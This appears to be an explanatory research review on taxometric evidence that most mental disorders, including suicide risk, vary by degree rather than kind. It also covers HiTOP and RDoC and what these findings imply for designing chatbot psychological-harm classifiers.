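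- **MAMBAC** (mean above minus below a cut) sorts people by one indicator and moves a cut along the ranking. At each position, it takes the average of a second indicator above the cut and subtracts the average below it. With a taxon, the difference peaks near the boundary between the groups. With a dimension, the curve sags in the middle like a bowl.
- **MAXEIG** (maximum eigenvalue) generalises Meehl's covariance method to any number of indicators. It uses overlapping slices and calculates one number for each, an eigenvalue, that summarises how strongly the remaining indicators vary together. (With only two remaining indicators, this is just the size of their covariance.) A peak again suggests a taxon and a flat line a dimension.
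- **L-Mode** (latent mode) combines all the indicators into one score per person, which reduces the noise, and then does look for humps. Two suggest a taxon and one a dimension.

For decades researchers judged these curves by eye, comparing them with textbook examples from idealised data. Real data are rarely so tidy, so someone who expected a taxon could often see a peak. Ruscio and Wang acknowledge that this gave confirmation bias "an outsized role".

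The comparison curve fit index, or CCFI, which Ruscio and two colleagues introduced in 2007, replaced the textbook curves with tailor-made ones. A computer generates two large artificial populations that resemble the real data in such things as the spread of scores and the correlations between indicators. One population consists of two groups and the other varies along a continuum. The researcher draws many samples from each, typically 100, puts them through the same procedure as the real data, and measures how far the real curve lies from each set of simulated curves. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* gives the formula:

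CCFI = distance from dimensional curves ÷ (distance from dimensional curves + distance from categorical curves)

If the real curve is 0.02 from the dimensional curves and 0.06 from the categorical ones, the CCFI is 0.02 / 0.08, or .25. Values near 0 favour a dimension, and values near 1 favour a taxon. Researchers average the index across procedures and commonly treat an average between .45 and .55 as ambiguous. A wider band, from .40 to .60, prevents most errors but leaves more studies without an answer.

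For the data to be suitable, Ruscio and Wang recommend a sample of at least 300 people, with at least 50 people and at least 10% of the sample in the suspected taxon. Each indicator should have four or more ordered values and separate the groups by at least 1.25 standard deviations. Within each group, the indicators should correlate at no more than .30. Data that fall short on one of these points can still be suitable if they are strong on another.

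### What 317 results add up to

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020), the meta-analysis that Lahey and colleagues cite against diagnostic categories, is the largest test of the question so far. It combined 317 CCFI findings from 183 articles. The overall CCFI estimate was .40, with a 95% confidence interval from .37 to .42. Of the individual findings, 75.7% favoured a dimension, 16.7% favoured a taxon and 7.6% were ambiguous.

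The data gave little support to the common assumption that mental disorders, unlike personality, differ in kind rather than degree. The estimate was .42 for psychopathology and .36 for normal variation, such as personality traits, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Results did vary by condition. These are the averages for the conditions closest to the harms that a psychological harm classifier looks for:

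| Area | Findings | Favouring a taxon | Average CCFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality disorders (except schizotypal) | 35 | 1 | .30 |
| Anxiety disorders | 44 | 1 | .33 |
| Mood disorders | 25 | 5 | .39 |
| Psychotic disorders | 9 | 1 | .41 |
| Substance use disorders | 19 | 8 | .49 |
| Eating disorders | 12 | 5 | .50 |
| Other, including suicide risk and self-injury | 7 | 3 | .50 |

The evidence for anxiety and depression is about as strong as any in this field, and Haslam and colleagues see little value in further taxometric studies of either. The evidence for psychosis points the same way, but it comes from only nine findings, and the confidence interval includes .50.

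Whether eating disorders are categorical or dimensional is unresolved. Their average of .50 reflects disagreement between studies, not a structure that is half category and half dimension. The studies may disagree because the area includes problems as different as anorexia, binge eating and dissatisfaction with one's body. The evidence did not clearly favour a taxon in any area as a whole.

Haslam and colleagues also looked at 185 findings from studies that had not used the CCFI. Of these, 57.8% favoured a taxon, over three times the share among studies that had used it. After allowing for the subject of each study, they estimated that the odds of a dimensional result were almost five times higher with the CCFI than without it. An earlier review, *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011), counted 38.9% of 311 findings as taxonic,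 but estimated the true figure at 14% after controlling for weaknesses in the methods.

Using the CCFI makes a large difference for schizotypy, the condition for which Meehl invented the method. Twenty-nine of 33 findings without the CCFI supported his taxon, compared with only one of 11 findings with it.

### The remaining candidates

Some psychological conditions may be real categories. Haslam and colleagues looked for variables where most findings favoured a taxon (a real category) and a different research group had replicated a taxonic result. Six psychological variables met both criteria: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Biological sex also met them, which is reassuring because the method should detect a known category.

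Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that their standard was low. Five of the six psychological candidates had just one replication. Paedophilia had more, but only four of its seven findings were taxonic. Suicide risk would not have qualified if they had counted a study of suicidal thoughts in the same category, and later taxometric studies have not settled whether it is taxonic.

The evidence that autism is a category now looks weaker as well. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language disorders. All five studies that tested whether ADHD itself is a category concluded that it is a dimension. The autism studies mostly concluded that autism is a category, but nearly all of that evidence came from samples that researchers had assembled in a way that can make a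 dimension look like a category.

Haslam and colleagues noticed that several of their candidate categories involve addiction or something like it. They speculated that some psychiatric categories may arise from learning, in which a habit reinforces itself until the person ends up in a distinct state, rather than from a gene or a germ.

If any harm on a classifier's list formed a taxon for this reason, emotional dependence on a chatbot would be a likely candidate, though none of the areas in the meta-analysis covers it. However, in the similar case of gaming, *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* found no sign of a separate group of addicted players in four representative surveys of German adolescents. This is only a hint that dependence on a chatbot is also a matter of degree, because gaming and confiding in a chatbot are different activities.

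### Could the method be missing real categories?

A taxon might be too rare for these tests to detect. If 1% of people belong to it, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, crowded into the last slice or two of the ranking, where any peak would be hard to see. This matters because half of the taxometric findings that Haslam and colleagues collected came from samples of fewer than 965 people.

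They offer several reasons to doubt that studies are missing taxa because they are rare. Researchers in the field know how large a sample a rare taxon requires. Samples have grown over the years, and results have become more dimensional. Within the meta-analysis, larger samples did not produce higher CCFIs. The most persuasive reason comes from comparing samples from the general population with samples of patients, among whom mental disorders are far more common. If studies were missing taxa because of their rarity, the taxa should show up among patients, but the average CCFI for psychopathology was .41 in the general population and .40 in clinical samples.

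That is good evidence against there being many hidden taxa among the disorders that clinics treat. It is weaker evidence about conditions that are rare even among patients, or whose sufferers seldom seek treatment.

### Could it be inventing false ones?

A researcher who is short of patients may recruit some from a clinic and add them to a sample of healthy volunteers. This leaves out many people whose symptoms fall between those of the two groups, so the data can show a gap that does not exist in the population.

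Toffalini and colleagues used a simulation to show how serious the problem can be. They generated a trait that varied smoothly along a bell curve, with no separate groups, and three noisy indicators of it. They counted anyone in the top 1% as diagnosed, then combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 diagnosed people and ran the usual procedures. Over 1,000 repetitions, the CCFI never fell below .80, and its median was .88, which is strong but false support for a taxon.

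Without the extra patients, the median CCFI was .47. This is below .50, which correctly points to a dimension, but it falls inside the ambiguous band even though the trait was purely dimensional. Toffalini and colleagues suspect that correlations between the indicators caused this. Such correlations are hard to avoid, because good indicators of the same dimension will correlate. The result also suggests that the method's accuracy depends on suitable data, which qualifies a figure that Haslam and colleagues quote from an earlier simulation study, where averaged CCFIs identified the correct structure 99.4% of the time.

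The studies reviewed by Toffalini and colleagues fit the simulation. Of the 31 analyses with evident or suspected mixing, 20 favoured a taxon, compared with 8 of the 54 where mixing was unlikely. However, Haslam and colleagues found no clear effect of combined samples in their much larger collection. Perhaps most of the mixing there was milder than in the simulation, where patients made up half of the sample. In either case, the error is only towards false taxa, so mixing may explain some of the taxonic findings but cannot explain why the great majority of findings are dimensional.

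### What if a condition is both?

Depression could be a distinct state that still varies from mild to severe. A test whose only possible results are "kind" or "degree" seems unable to show both.

Ruscio and Wang count a structure as categorical if it consists of two groups, even if people within one or both groups differ by degree. So a taxonic result does not mean that everyone in the taxon is equally ill.

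Meehl's formula assumes that indicators are uncorrelated within each group. But if severity varies within the depressed group, the more severely ill members will tend to have both worse insomnia and a greater loss of interest, so the two symptoms will correlate. *A Comparison of the Factor Mixture Model and Taxometric Procedures* (2008) makes this criticism. The procedures tolerate some correlation, hence Ruscio and Wang's limit of .30, but the correlation might exceed that limit in a condition with a wide range of severity, and some hybrids could then be misclassified as dimensions.

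Haslam and colleagues accept that taxometric procedures are not the only way to decide the question. The main alternative is to fit several statistical models to the same data and see which describes it best:

| Model | How it describes people | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Factor model | Everyone lies somewhere on one or more continuous dimensions | Finds too many dimensions if there are really groups |
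| Latent class model | Everyone belongs to a group, with no differences of degree inside it | Finds too many groups if there is really a continuum |
| Factor mixture model | Everyone belongs to a group and also varies by degree inside it | Needs well-separated groups with enough people in each |

A researcher who fits only latent class models to a smooth continuum of depression may find three groups, "mild", "moderate" and "severe", and report them as three types of depression when they are only slices of the continuum. Lubke and Neale simulated data with known structures and found that comparing different factor mixture models usually identified the correct model.

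Factor mixture models therefore handle hybrids better than taxometric procedures, but they do not remove the other problems. Lubke and Miller (2014), in *Does nature have joints worth carving?*, explain that the results of taxometrics, clustering and mixture models all depend on how common the symptoms are in the sample and on whether the sample comes from a clinic or the general population. Toffalini and colleagues also tried a mixture model on their artificial samples. It too consistently indicated two groups when they had added patients and one when they had not.

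Given these objections, undetected hybrids and a few rare taxa could still exist. But the objections give little reason to think that anxiety or depression is a taxon, because the dimensional results for both are numerous and consistent.

### From answers to messages

These studies mostly analysed questionnaires and interviews, whereas a classifier reads messages, so applying their results to text is less secure than it may look. Of the 502 taxometric findings that Haslam and colleagues collected, 69% were based on self-ratings, 21% on interviews and 10% on ratings by someone else.

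Everyone who fills out a questionnaire answers the same questions, so a zero for sleep on the PHQ-9 means that the person reported no trouble sleeping. A chatbot user who never mentions sleep may be sleeping well, or may only have asked about something unrelated. A classifier that treats this missing information as a zero will underestimate the distress of people who say little.

What people choose to disclose can also make a continuum look like two groups. Two equally hopeless users can send very different messages if one says how they feel and the other asks only for help with homework. Conversely, a true taxon can look like a continuum, because uncertainty about who belongs to it would spread a classifier's scores out between 0 and 1.

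A developer cannot infer the structure of a condition from the shape of a classifier's scores, or the shape of the scores from the structure of the condition. The first mistake is particularly tempting because of how developers collect data. They often build a training set by combining posts from a forum about suicide with posts from forums about ordinary subjects, the same kind of mixing that produced false taxa in the simulation by Toffalini and colleagues. If the scores then cluster at the two ends, this may only show that the developer left out the people in the middle.

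This research does not apply to some labels. For example, a label for whether a chatbot's reply encouraged a delusion describes the reply, so findings about the structure of psychosis in people cannot settle it.

Even so, the evidence gives a designer reason not to assume that a yes/no label for a user's depression or anxiety marks a natural boundary. The designer chooses where to draw the line and needs a practical reason for it, such as how many people it would lead to help and how many it would bother needlessly. Toffalini and colleagues make the same point about diagnosis, arguing that severity, impairment, risk and the expected benefit of support can all justify a threshold on a continuous trait. One of those colleagues is Sonuga-Barke, whose case for categories also rested on clinical decisions.

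The evidence also strengthens the case for recording degrees when annotators can do so reliably. Even if a condition is a taxon, its severity may vary from person to person, so a graded record remains useful. But taxometric research cannot establish how many levels a scale should have, where to divide them, or whether annotators will agree on them.

Researchers could test directly whether findings from questionnaires also hold for conversations. They might recruit a random sample of consenting users and have annotators read several weeks of each person's conversations, rating signs such as hopelessness, withdrawal and poor sleep on scales with at least four levels. They could then apply taxometric procedures to the ratings, much as they do to questionnaire scores. The annotators would need a way to record that a sign never came up. They should also not know which result the researchers expect,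 because an annotator who believes there are two types of user may rate doubtful cases as more extreme than they are.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, researchers would need a sample of over 33,000 users to expect 50 with such signs, and those 50 would still be far below the recommended 10% of the sample. Adding users whom a classifier had already flagged would raise that share, but it would also bring back the problem of mixed samples.

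## Is suicide risk an exception?

Suicide risk was one of six psychological conditions that Haslam and colleagues thought might be a taxon, and it is the harm for which a classifier's mistakes matter most. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether people at high risk form a separate group, with conflicting results.

### Evidence for a high-risk group

The strongest support comes from the American military. Holm-Denoma and Witte (2015), in *A Taxometric Study of Suicide Risk*, analysed questionnaires from 1,773 people, most of them on active duty and 77% of them men. They used six indicators: lifetime number of suicide attempts, the medical seriousness of the worst attempt, how seriously the person had ever wanted to die, current suicidal thoughts, current planning, and insomnia.

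The Military Suicide Research Consortium's *A Taxometric Investigation of Suicide* compares serious suicide risk to strep throat, which a patient either has or doesn't have, rather than to back pain, which varies in degree. The CCFI, which supports a taxon above .55 and a dimension below .45, was .85 for MAMBAC and .77 for MAXEIG. About 36% of the sample fell into the high-risk group. Holm-Denoma and Witte published the full analysis with three colleagues in 2017.

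People in the high-risk group scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others on hopelessness, suicidal desire and perceived burdensomeness (the belief that one is a burden to others). The gap in suicidal desire is unsurprising because it was one of the indicators, but hopelessness and burdensomeness were not indicators.

In 2018 a different team repeated the test on 2,385 psychiatric inpatients, who had completed measures of suicidal thoughts and behaviour on admission. The results were .80 for MAMBAC, .71 for MAXEIG and .52 for L-Mode, with an average of .68. Nearly all of these patients were severely ill, so the military result should have weakened in this sample if it had only separated ill people from healthy ones. The two groups of inpatients also differed more on measures directly about suicide than on depression or hopelessness.

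### Evidence for a gradient

A 2015 study of 334 depressed adolescents reached the opposite conclusion. It used a questionnaire that covered only suicidal thoughts, and both of its procedures, MAXEIG and L-Mode, indicated a continuum.

In *Non-Suicidal Self-Injury and Suicidal Self-Injury*, Orlando (2012) tested whether students who injure themselves intending to die differ in kind from those who injure themselves without that intent. The CCFI did not clearly favour either answer, but the curves looked dimensional, so she concluded that self-injury lies on a continuum. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the CCFI was meant to replace judging curves by eye. Later researchers have cited the 2015 published version on opposite sides of the dispute.

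*Reexamining the latent structure of suicidal thoughts using taxometric analysis* (Siddaway, Holm-Denoma and colleagues, 2021) concluded that suicidal thoughts are dimensional. It applied three procedures to several sets of indicators in two large samples, which included many people with current or recent suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Three of the four researchers, Holm-Denoma, Witte and Ruscio, had also worked on the military study that found a taxon, so the conflict is not simply between rival groups who analyse data differently.

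Siddaway and colleagues also combined the existing studies in a meta-analysis. The average CCFI was .48, which is ambiguous. They considered it too early to draw a firm conclusion and suggested that suicidal thoughts and suicidal actions might have different structures.

### Thinking about suicide and acting on it

Only a minority of people who think about suicide go on to attempt it. Ideation-to-action theories try to explain this by attributing suicidal thoughts and attempts to different causes. According to the interpersonal theory, people come to want to die when they feel they belong nowhere and are a burden to others. They become able to make a serious attempt only if they have also lost some of their fear of death and tolerate pain more easily.

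The integrated motivational-volitional model divides the path to suicide into three phases. In the first, a person's circumstances and vulnerabilities form the background. Suicidal thoughts develop in the second, the motivational phase. In the third, the volitional phase, factors such as planning influence whether the person moves from thoughts to an attempt.

Separate causes don't imply separate kinds of people. Height and weight have partly different causes, and both vary by degree. The theories do suggest that a test that mixes indicators of suicidal thoughts and actions could give an unclear answer, so it makes sense to test them separately.

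Researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul did this with 384 men and 668 women who had mood disorders. *Sex differences in the latent structure of suicide risk* describes two sets of three indicators. The first, on suicidal thoughts, covered whether patients believed their death would relieve others, how long their worst recent suicidal thoughts lasted, and whether they currently had such thoughts. The second, on suicidal action, covered current planning, the number of past attempts, and whether anything, such as family or religion, had held them back.

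Only the men's action indicators pointed to a taxon, with an average CCFI of .60. The women's action indicators averaged .38, which favours a dimension. For thoughts, the women's average of .31 was clearly dimensional, and the men's average of .49 was ambiguous.

In *Persistently ambiguous*, Carvalho, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of Brazilian adults recruited online. The first group of 547 people completed the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation, which gave three indicators: the wish for death, active desire for suicide, and preparation. The second group of 989 people completed the Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale. The researchers used only its questions on distress, interference with daily life and closeness to an attempt, because the questions on how often suicidal thoughts came and how well people could control them did not separate high scorers from low scorers well enough.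 The averages were .46 for the first group and .45 for the second.

Here are the index values for each procedure:

| Sample | Indicators | MAMBAC | MAXEIG | L-Mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,773 people, mostly military | Thoughts, plans, past attempts, insomnia | .85 | .77 | – | .81 |
| 2,385 inpatients | Thoughts and behaviour | .80 | .71 | .52 | .68 |
| 384 Korean men | Thoughts | .56 | .37 | .55 | .49 |
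| 384 Korean men | Action | .70 | .66 | .45 | .60 |
| 668 Korean women | Thoughts | .23 | .27 | .44 | .31 |
| 668 Korean women | Action | .43 | .40 | .30 | .38 |
| 547 Brazilian adults | Beck scale | .58 | .36 | .44 | .46 |
| 989 Brazilian adults | Attributes scale | .59 | .36 | .39 | .45 |

L-Mode, the procedure that tests directly for two humps, does not exceed .55 in any row. This doesn't cancel the taxonic results, because an average across procedures is more trustworthy than any one of them, but L-Mode should also detect a sharply separate group. The two Brazilian averages also combine conflicting results, with MAMBAC leaning towards a taxon and MAXEIG pointing to a dimension.

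The choice of cutoffs also matters. Carvalho and colleagues treat everything from .40 to .60 as ambiguous. By that stricter rule, the Korean men's .60 only just counts as a taxon, and the .58 from a second method of calculation is ambiguous. Carvalho and colleagues recalculated their own results with the second method and got .57 for the Beck scale and .43 for the other. The usual cutoffs would classify the first as a taxon and the second as a dimension.

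### Why do the studies disagree?

Differences in the indicators explain much of the variation in results. Every taxon in the table comes from a test that included plans or past behaviour. The Brazilian results also fit, because preparation and closeness to an attempt are nearer to action than a passing wish to be dead. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the frequency of thoughts may vary by degree while starting to prepare is a more abrupt change, so analysing them together gives an ambiguous result. But if action were always categorical, the Korean women and Orlando's students should also have shown a taxon.

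*The latent structure of depression symptoms and suicidal thoughts in Brazilian youths* (Baptista, Cunha and Hauck, 2019) is a reason to be cautious about explaining every ambiguous result this way. Its indicators covered symptoms of depression and suicidal thoughts but no actions, and the average across 2,587 children and adolescents was still an ambiguous .497. A second method sorted the participants into five classes, but these were only five levels of depression.

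Sex is another possible explanation. The Seoul researchers noticed that women made up more than 70% of the sample in every earlier study that found a dimension, whereas the military sample was mostly male. They suggest that men may move from thoughts to a decision more quickly, which would leave fewer men in between. They call this speculative, since they saw each patient only once, but the difference remained when they matched the women to the men by age and number.

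Outside Seoul, the evidence on sex is mixed. The Seoul researchers describe only one of the two earlier taxonic studies, the military one, as mostly male, so the inpatient result needs another explanation. Women made up 51% of one Brazilian sample and 87% of the other, yet the averages were almost the same. The recalculated values, .57 and .43, do differ in the expected direction, but the two samples also completed different questionnaires. The Korean result is an interesting lead, but it comes from 384 men at one hospital and needs replication.

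The type of sample could also matter. The military data came from 16 studies, and many participants had joined the studies because they had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide. This resembles the mixing that produced false taxa in the simulation by Toffalini and colleagues, and it might have inflated the military result. It explains the inpatient result less convincingly, because the inpatients were all severely ill. Illness itself does not produce a taxon either, because the depressed adolescents were also patients and their suicidal thoughts formed a continuum.

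A subtler problem is that the "high-risk group" in the military sample might partly be the group of people with a past attempt. Anyone who has never attempted suicide scores zero both for the number of attempts and for the seriousness of the worst one, and those two indicators alone already split the sample in two. Conversely, in an unpublished study from 2005, Gibb, Andover and Miller found a taxon among 233 depressed inpatients and identified it as people with multiple attempts, but Holm-Denoma and Witte think it may really have been a high-risk group.

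The Korean data show that counting past attempts is not enough to create a taxon, although it could still strengthen one. The same indicators produced no taxon among the women, even though 56% of them had attempted suicide. Among the men, the researchers estimated that 63% belonged to the taxon, but only 47% had ever attempted suicide. If both figures are right, at least 16% of the men belonged to it without a past attempt.

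It is also unclear whether the men's taxon is specific to suicidal action. According to the interpersonal theory, fearlessness about death should distinguish people who act from people who only think about suicide. Men in the taxon differed from other men by only 0.30 standard deviations on that measure. They differed by 1.04 standard deviations in how much they felt they were a burden, which the theory uses to explain suicidal thoughts. The taxon may therefore consist of men who are worse off in general, rather than men who have moved from thinking about suicide to acting on it.

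The evidence that suicidal thoughts vary by degree is fairly good, though less consistent than the evidence for anxiety or depression. It is still unclear whether the risk of acting on them has a natural boundary, and the answer may differ between groups of people.

### One ladder or a separate record for actions

Many classifiers put thoughts, plans and attempts on a single ladder. The four-level scale that Krishnan and colleagues use runs from Indicator to Attempt, for example. A designer could instead grade the severity of thoughts on one scale and record planning and behaviour separately. Three invented messages show the difference:

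| Message | Single ladder | Separate record |
|---|---|---|
| "I think about dying all day, but I could never do that to my kids." | Thoughts | Severe thoughts; no plan or attempt mentioned |
| "The thoughts aren't that strong, but I've chosen the day." | Planning | Mild thoughts; plan stated |
| "I tried to kill myself at 19. I'm so glad I'm still here." | Attempt | No current thoughts; past attempt |

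The ladder puts the last user at the top, although they seem to be in the least immediate danger of the three. A designer could tell annotators to ignore past attempts, but a past attempt is one of the main known risk factors and may matter if the same user later becomes hopeless. The first user's thoughts, meanwhile, could get much worse without moving them up the ladder until they mentioned a plan.

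Research on questionnaires supports keeping the two separate. *An empirical investigation of the distinction between passive and active* (2023) summarises studies of the 19-item Scale for Suicide Ideation, which covers how often and how intensely people think about suicide, how specific their plans are, and whether they have begun to prepare. The studies used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Most found two groups, suicidal desire and resolved planning or preparation, and a few found three. A single total score would therefore combine two quantities that can change separately.

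Factor analysis assumes dimensions from the start, so it cannot show whether planning differs in kind or in degree. A separate record is useful either way, but the uncertainty affects what form it should take. A plan can be vague or detailed, and the women's results in Seoul give no reason to reduce planning to yes or no, so a designer might use a few grades. An attempt either happened or did not, so it can be a yes/no item even if people who attempt suicide turn out not to be a distinct kind of person.

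Passive wishes to be dead also belong on the scale for thoughts, and reviewers should not ignore them even if they receive a low grade. People with passive suicidal thoughts resemble people with active ones in their psychiatric conditions and other characteristics associated with risk.

The ladder has two advantages over a separate record. Annotators make one judgement per message instead of several, and a reviewer with a long queue can see at once which case ranks highest. If strong thoughts and detailed plans nearly always appeared together in real conversations, the separate record would add work but little information. Nobody can judge this from questionnaires, but a developer could check it by having annotators label a sample of conversations both ways. A developer who keeps separate records can still give reviewers a single rank by applying a fixed rule.

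### What a taxon would and would not justify

If further studies confirmed a high-risk taxon, designers and clinicians would have a principled place to draw a line. The Military Suicide Research Consortium's *Individuals at high risk for suicide are categorically distinct* suggests that, if the finding is replicated further, a short questionnaire might sort people into the two groups about as well as a long one, and clinics could reserve their most intensive treatments for the high-risk group. The Seoul researchers go further and recommend intensive help for men who approach or cross the threshold, and help graded by severity for women. A chatbot developer shouldn't build that into a classifier yet, because it would mean giving men and women different thresholds based on one study of outpatients, and the classifier often wouldn't know the user's sex.

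Finding a taxon would not show that anyone can predict who will attempt suicide. Neither the military study nor the Korean one followed people over time to see whether members of the high-risk group made more attempts. In the unpublished study of 233 inpatients, membership predicted an increase in suicidal thoughts over the six months after discharge, but suicidal thoughts are a different outcome from attempts. The groups are also too broad to identify by themselves the few people who are about to act. They included 36% of one sample and 63% of the men in another.

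Even if a taxon exists, a classifier might not be able to detect its members from text. Someone may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or a plan, but few people will volunteer how many attempts they have made, how medically serious the worst one was and how they have been sleeping, so the classifier would still have to return a probability of membership.

The most useful next study would follow people over time and test whether adding membership in the high-risk group to a graded score improves predictions of later suicide attempts. If it did, designers would have a reason to look for signs of membership in conversations. If it didn't, they could use the graded score and leave the question of whether the group is a taxon to psychiatrists.

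## What dimensional psychiatry offers a classifier

If most psychological problems vary by degree, a designer still has to decide which scales to use. A classifier could rate depression as a whole, rate low mood, guilt and poor sleep separately, or give one score for general distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists dissatisfied with diagnoses have worked on the same problem for decades. Their answers come from questionnaires and clinical interviews, so only some of them apply to conversations with a chatbot.

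### Why diagnoses disappoint

Many people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder also meet those for another. *Meta-analysis of structural evidence for the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) model* (Ringwald, Forbes and Wright, 2023) pooled studies of how 23 diagnoses from the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, occur together. Major depression had a correlation of .47 with generalised anxiety disorder and .44 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). These correlations treat each diagnosis as the top end of a continuous scale, so the overlap they imply depends on how common the disorders are. For example, if 10% of people had depression and 5% had generalised anxiety, a correlation of .47 would mean that about 36% of people with generalised anxiety also had depression.

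People with the same diagnosis can also have few symptoms in common. For major depression, the DSM requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 different combinations of symptoms, and two people can both meet the criteria while sharing only one symptom.

*DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in Psychiatry at the Margins, describes three invented patients who all meet the criteria for depression. The first is suicidal, feels guilty and wakes early. The second is irritable, restless and anxious, and the third is suspicious, panicky and easily distracted. A classifier that labelled all three "depression" would hide that only the first is suicidal.

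The threshold of five symptoms is also fairly arbitrary. Robert Spitzer, who led the 1980 edition of the DSM, explained that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much" (Psychiatry at the Margins, *Examining APA’s Proposed Redesign of the DSM*, 2026). Under this threshold, someone with four severe symptoms does not receive the diagnosis.

### HiTOP, level by level

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) replaces diagnoses with graded dimensions. A consortium of researchers developed it by looking at which symptoms and disorders tend to occur in the same people.

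Suppose a user called Maya tells a chatbot over several weeks that she lies awake worrying about money, feels worthless and no longer enjoys anything. She still sees her friends, rarely drinks and has no unusual beliefs. Her profile on HiTOP's five levels might look like this:

| Level | What it contains | Maya's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Single signs, such as insomnia or guilt | Insomnia, worry, worthlessness and loss of pleasure all high |
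| Syndromes | Symptoms that go together, about as broad as a diagnosis | Depression high, generalised anxiety moderate, PTSD low |
| Subfactors | Related syndromes, such as distress or fear | Distress high, fear low |
| Spectra | Still broader groups | Internalizing high, the rest low |
| General factor | What most forms of mental illness share | Somewhat raised |

*Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* describes six spectra. Internalizing covers problems such as depression and anxiety, thought disorder covers psychosis and odd beliefs, and detachment covers withdrawal from other people. Disinhibition includes impulsive behaviour and substance use, and antagonism includes hostility and grandiosity. The sixth spectrum, which covers bodily symptoms, is provisional.

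A clinician can use whichever level suits the decision. The broad levels summarise a lot in one number, so they lose detail. Someone who heard voices but was otherwise coping might have the same general score as Maya.

### Do the dimensions hold up?

The consortium first assembled HiTOP by reading the literature and judging how the findings fit together. Ringwald and colleagues later tested it statistically. They combined 48 samples from 35 articles, covering 120,596 people whom researchers had assessed by clinical interview, and applied factor analysis, which gives each diagnosis a loading on each dimension it finds. The further a loading is from 0, the more strongly the diagnosis reflects that dimension.

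Five dimensions emerged, and they closely resembled five of HiTOP's spectra. These are the loadings for some diagnoses related to the harms on a classifier's list, along with their loadings when the researchers allowed only one general dimension:

| Diagnosis | Main spectrum | Loading | Loading on general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | Internalizing | .72 | .58 |
| Generalised anxiety | Internalizing | .58 | .54 |
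| PTSD | Internalizing | .56 | .58 |
| Anorexia or bulimia | Internalizing | .42 | .30 |
| Psychotic disorders | Thought disorder | .44 | .45 |
| Drug use disorder | Disinhibition | .74 | .40 |

The model fitted the data fairly well, meeting one of the three conventional benchmarks that Ringwald and colleagues list and narrowly missing the other two. They had to leave out bipolar disorder and dependent personality disorder to get five dimensions that made sense.

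Both omissions matter for a chatbot. Dependent personality disorder is the nearest diagnosis to emotional dependence. Ringwald and colleagues suspect it caused trouble because some of its criteria overlap heavily with other disorders while others resemble nothing else in the DSM. HiTOP therefore has no well-tested scale for a user who can't cope without a chatbot. The place of mania is also uncertain, because only two of the studies measured both bipolar disorder and the antagonistic personality disorders.

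This meta-analysis could not test HiTOP's lower levels because it started from whole diagnoses. *Reconstructing Psychopathology*, a later study led by Miriam Forbes, one of the meta-analysis's three authors, started from symptoms. Her team split the DSM into individual symptoms and surveyed 14,762 people about their experiences, presenting the 680 items in random order so that the DSM's groupings would not influence the answers. The researchers accepted a cluster of symptoms only if two statistical methods both produced it, and they set aside 3,000 people's answers to check the results.

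The study found 139 clusters of symptoms, in 27 subfactors and eight spectra. The upper levels looked much like HiTOP. Major depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD did not appear as clusters, because their symptoms were scattered among smaller groups. Suicidality formed its own cluster, separate from depressed mood, self-criticism and guilt, which is a good reason for a classifier to rate suicidal thinking separately from depression.

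The finest details are the least certain. The survey covered the past 12 months and did not account for context, so it counted insomnia from alcohol withdrawal the same as insomnia from worry. *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* also built a hierarchy from individual questionnaire items, but the hierarchy only partly matched HiTOP. Because factor analysis assumes dimensions, none of this work adds to the taxometric evidence.

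### The general factor

The general factor is weak grounds for rating every user on one scale of general psychological risk, because such a factor is almost bound to appear when nearly all the correlations are positive, whatever the reason for them. Of the 253 correlations between diagnoses that Ringwald and colleagues pooled, only one was negative, at −.04. Forbes and colleagues call their version of the factor the "Big Everything", to avoid suggesting that they have discovered a real entity.

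Good statistical fit doesn't show which model is right either. *Misbegotten methodologies and forgotten lessons* compared several models that combine a general factor with specific ones. All fitted well, but they differed in how well they replicated and in what the general factor meant.

The general factor, whatever it means, is a poor guide to some harms. Squaring a disorder's loading on the factor gives the share of the differences between people in that disorder that the factor accounts for. That share is about 34% for major depression (.58²) but 9% for anorexia and bulimia (.30²), so a general score would be of very little use in identifying who has an eating disorder.

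### Starting from biology

The US National Institute of Mental Health launched the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) as another alternative to diagnoses based on symptoms. *The role of RDoC in future classification of mental disorders* (Cuthbert, 2020) explains that RDoC's dimensions are based on both observable behaviour and neurobiology. To study fear, an RDoC researcher might measure how strongly people startle, how quickly they avoid a threat and how their brains respond to it. A HiTOP researcher would be more likely to ask people about their fears and see which other symptoms fearful people report.

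A text classifier has no access to startle responses or brain scans, so RDoC currently offers it little. The committee planning the next DSM acknowledges that even clinicians still have no biological marker accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease.

### Dimensions in the next DSM

That committee wants to keep diagnoses and add dimensions to them. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes that assessments have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses that vary in specificity and severity, and features common to many disorders. In Psychiatric Times' *Envisioning a New Diagnostic Manual* (2026), the committee's vice chair, Jonathan Alpert, gives irritability, fear and sleep disturbance as examples of these shared features.

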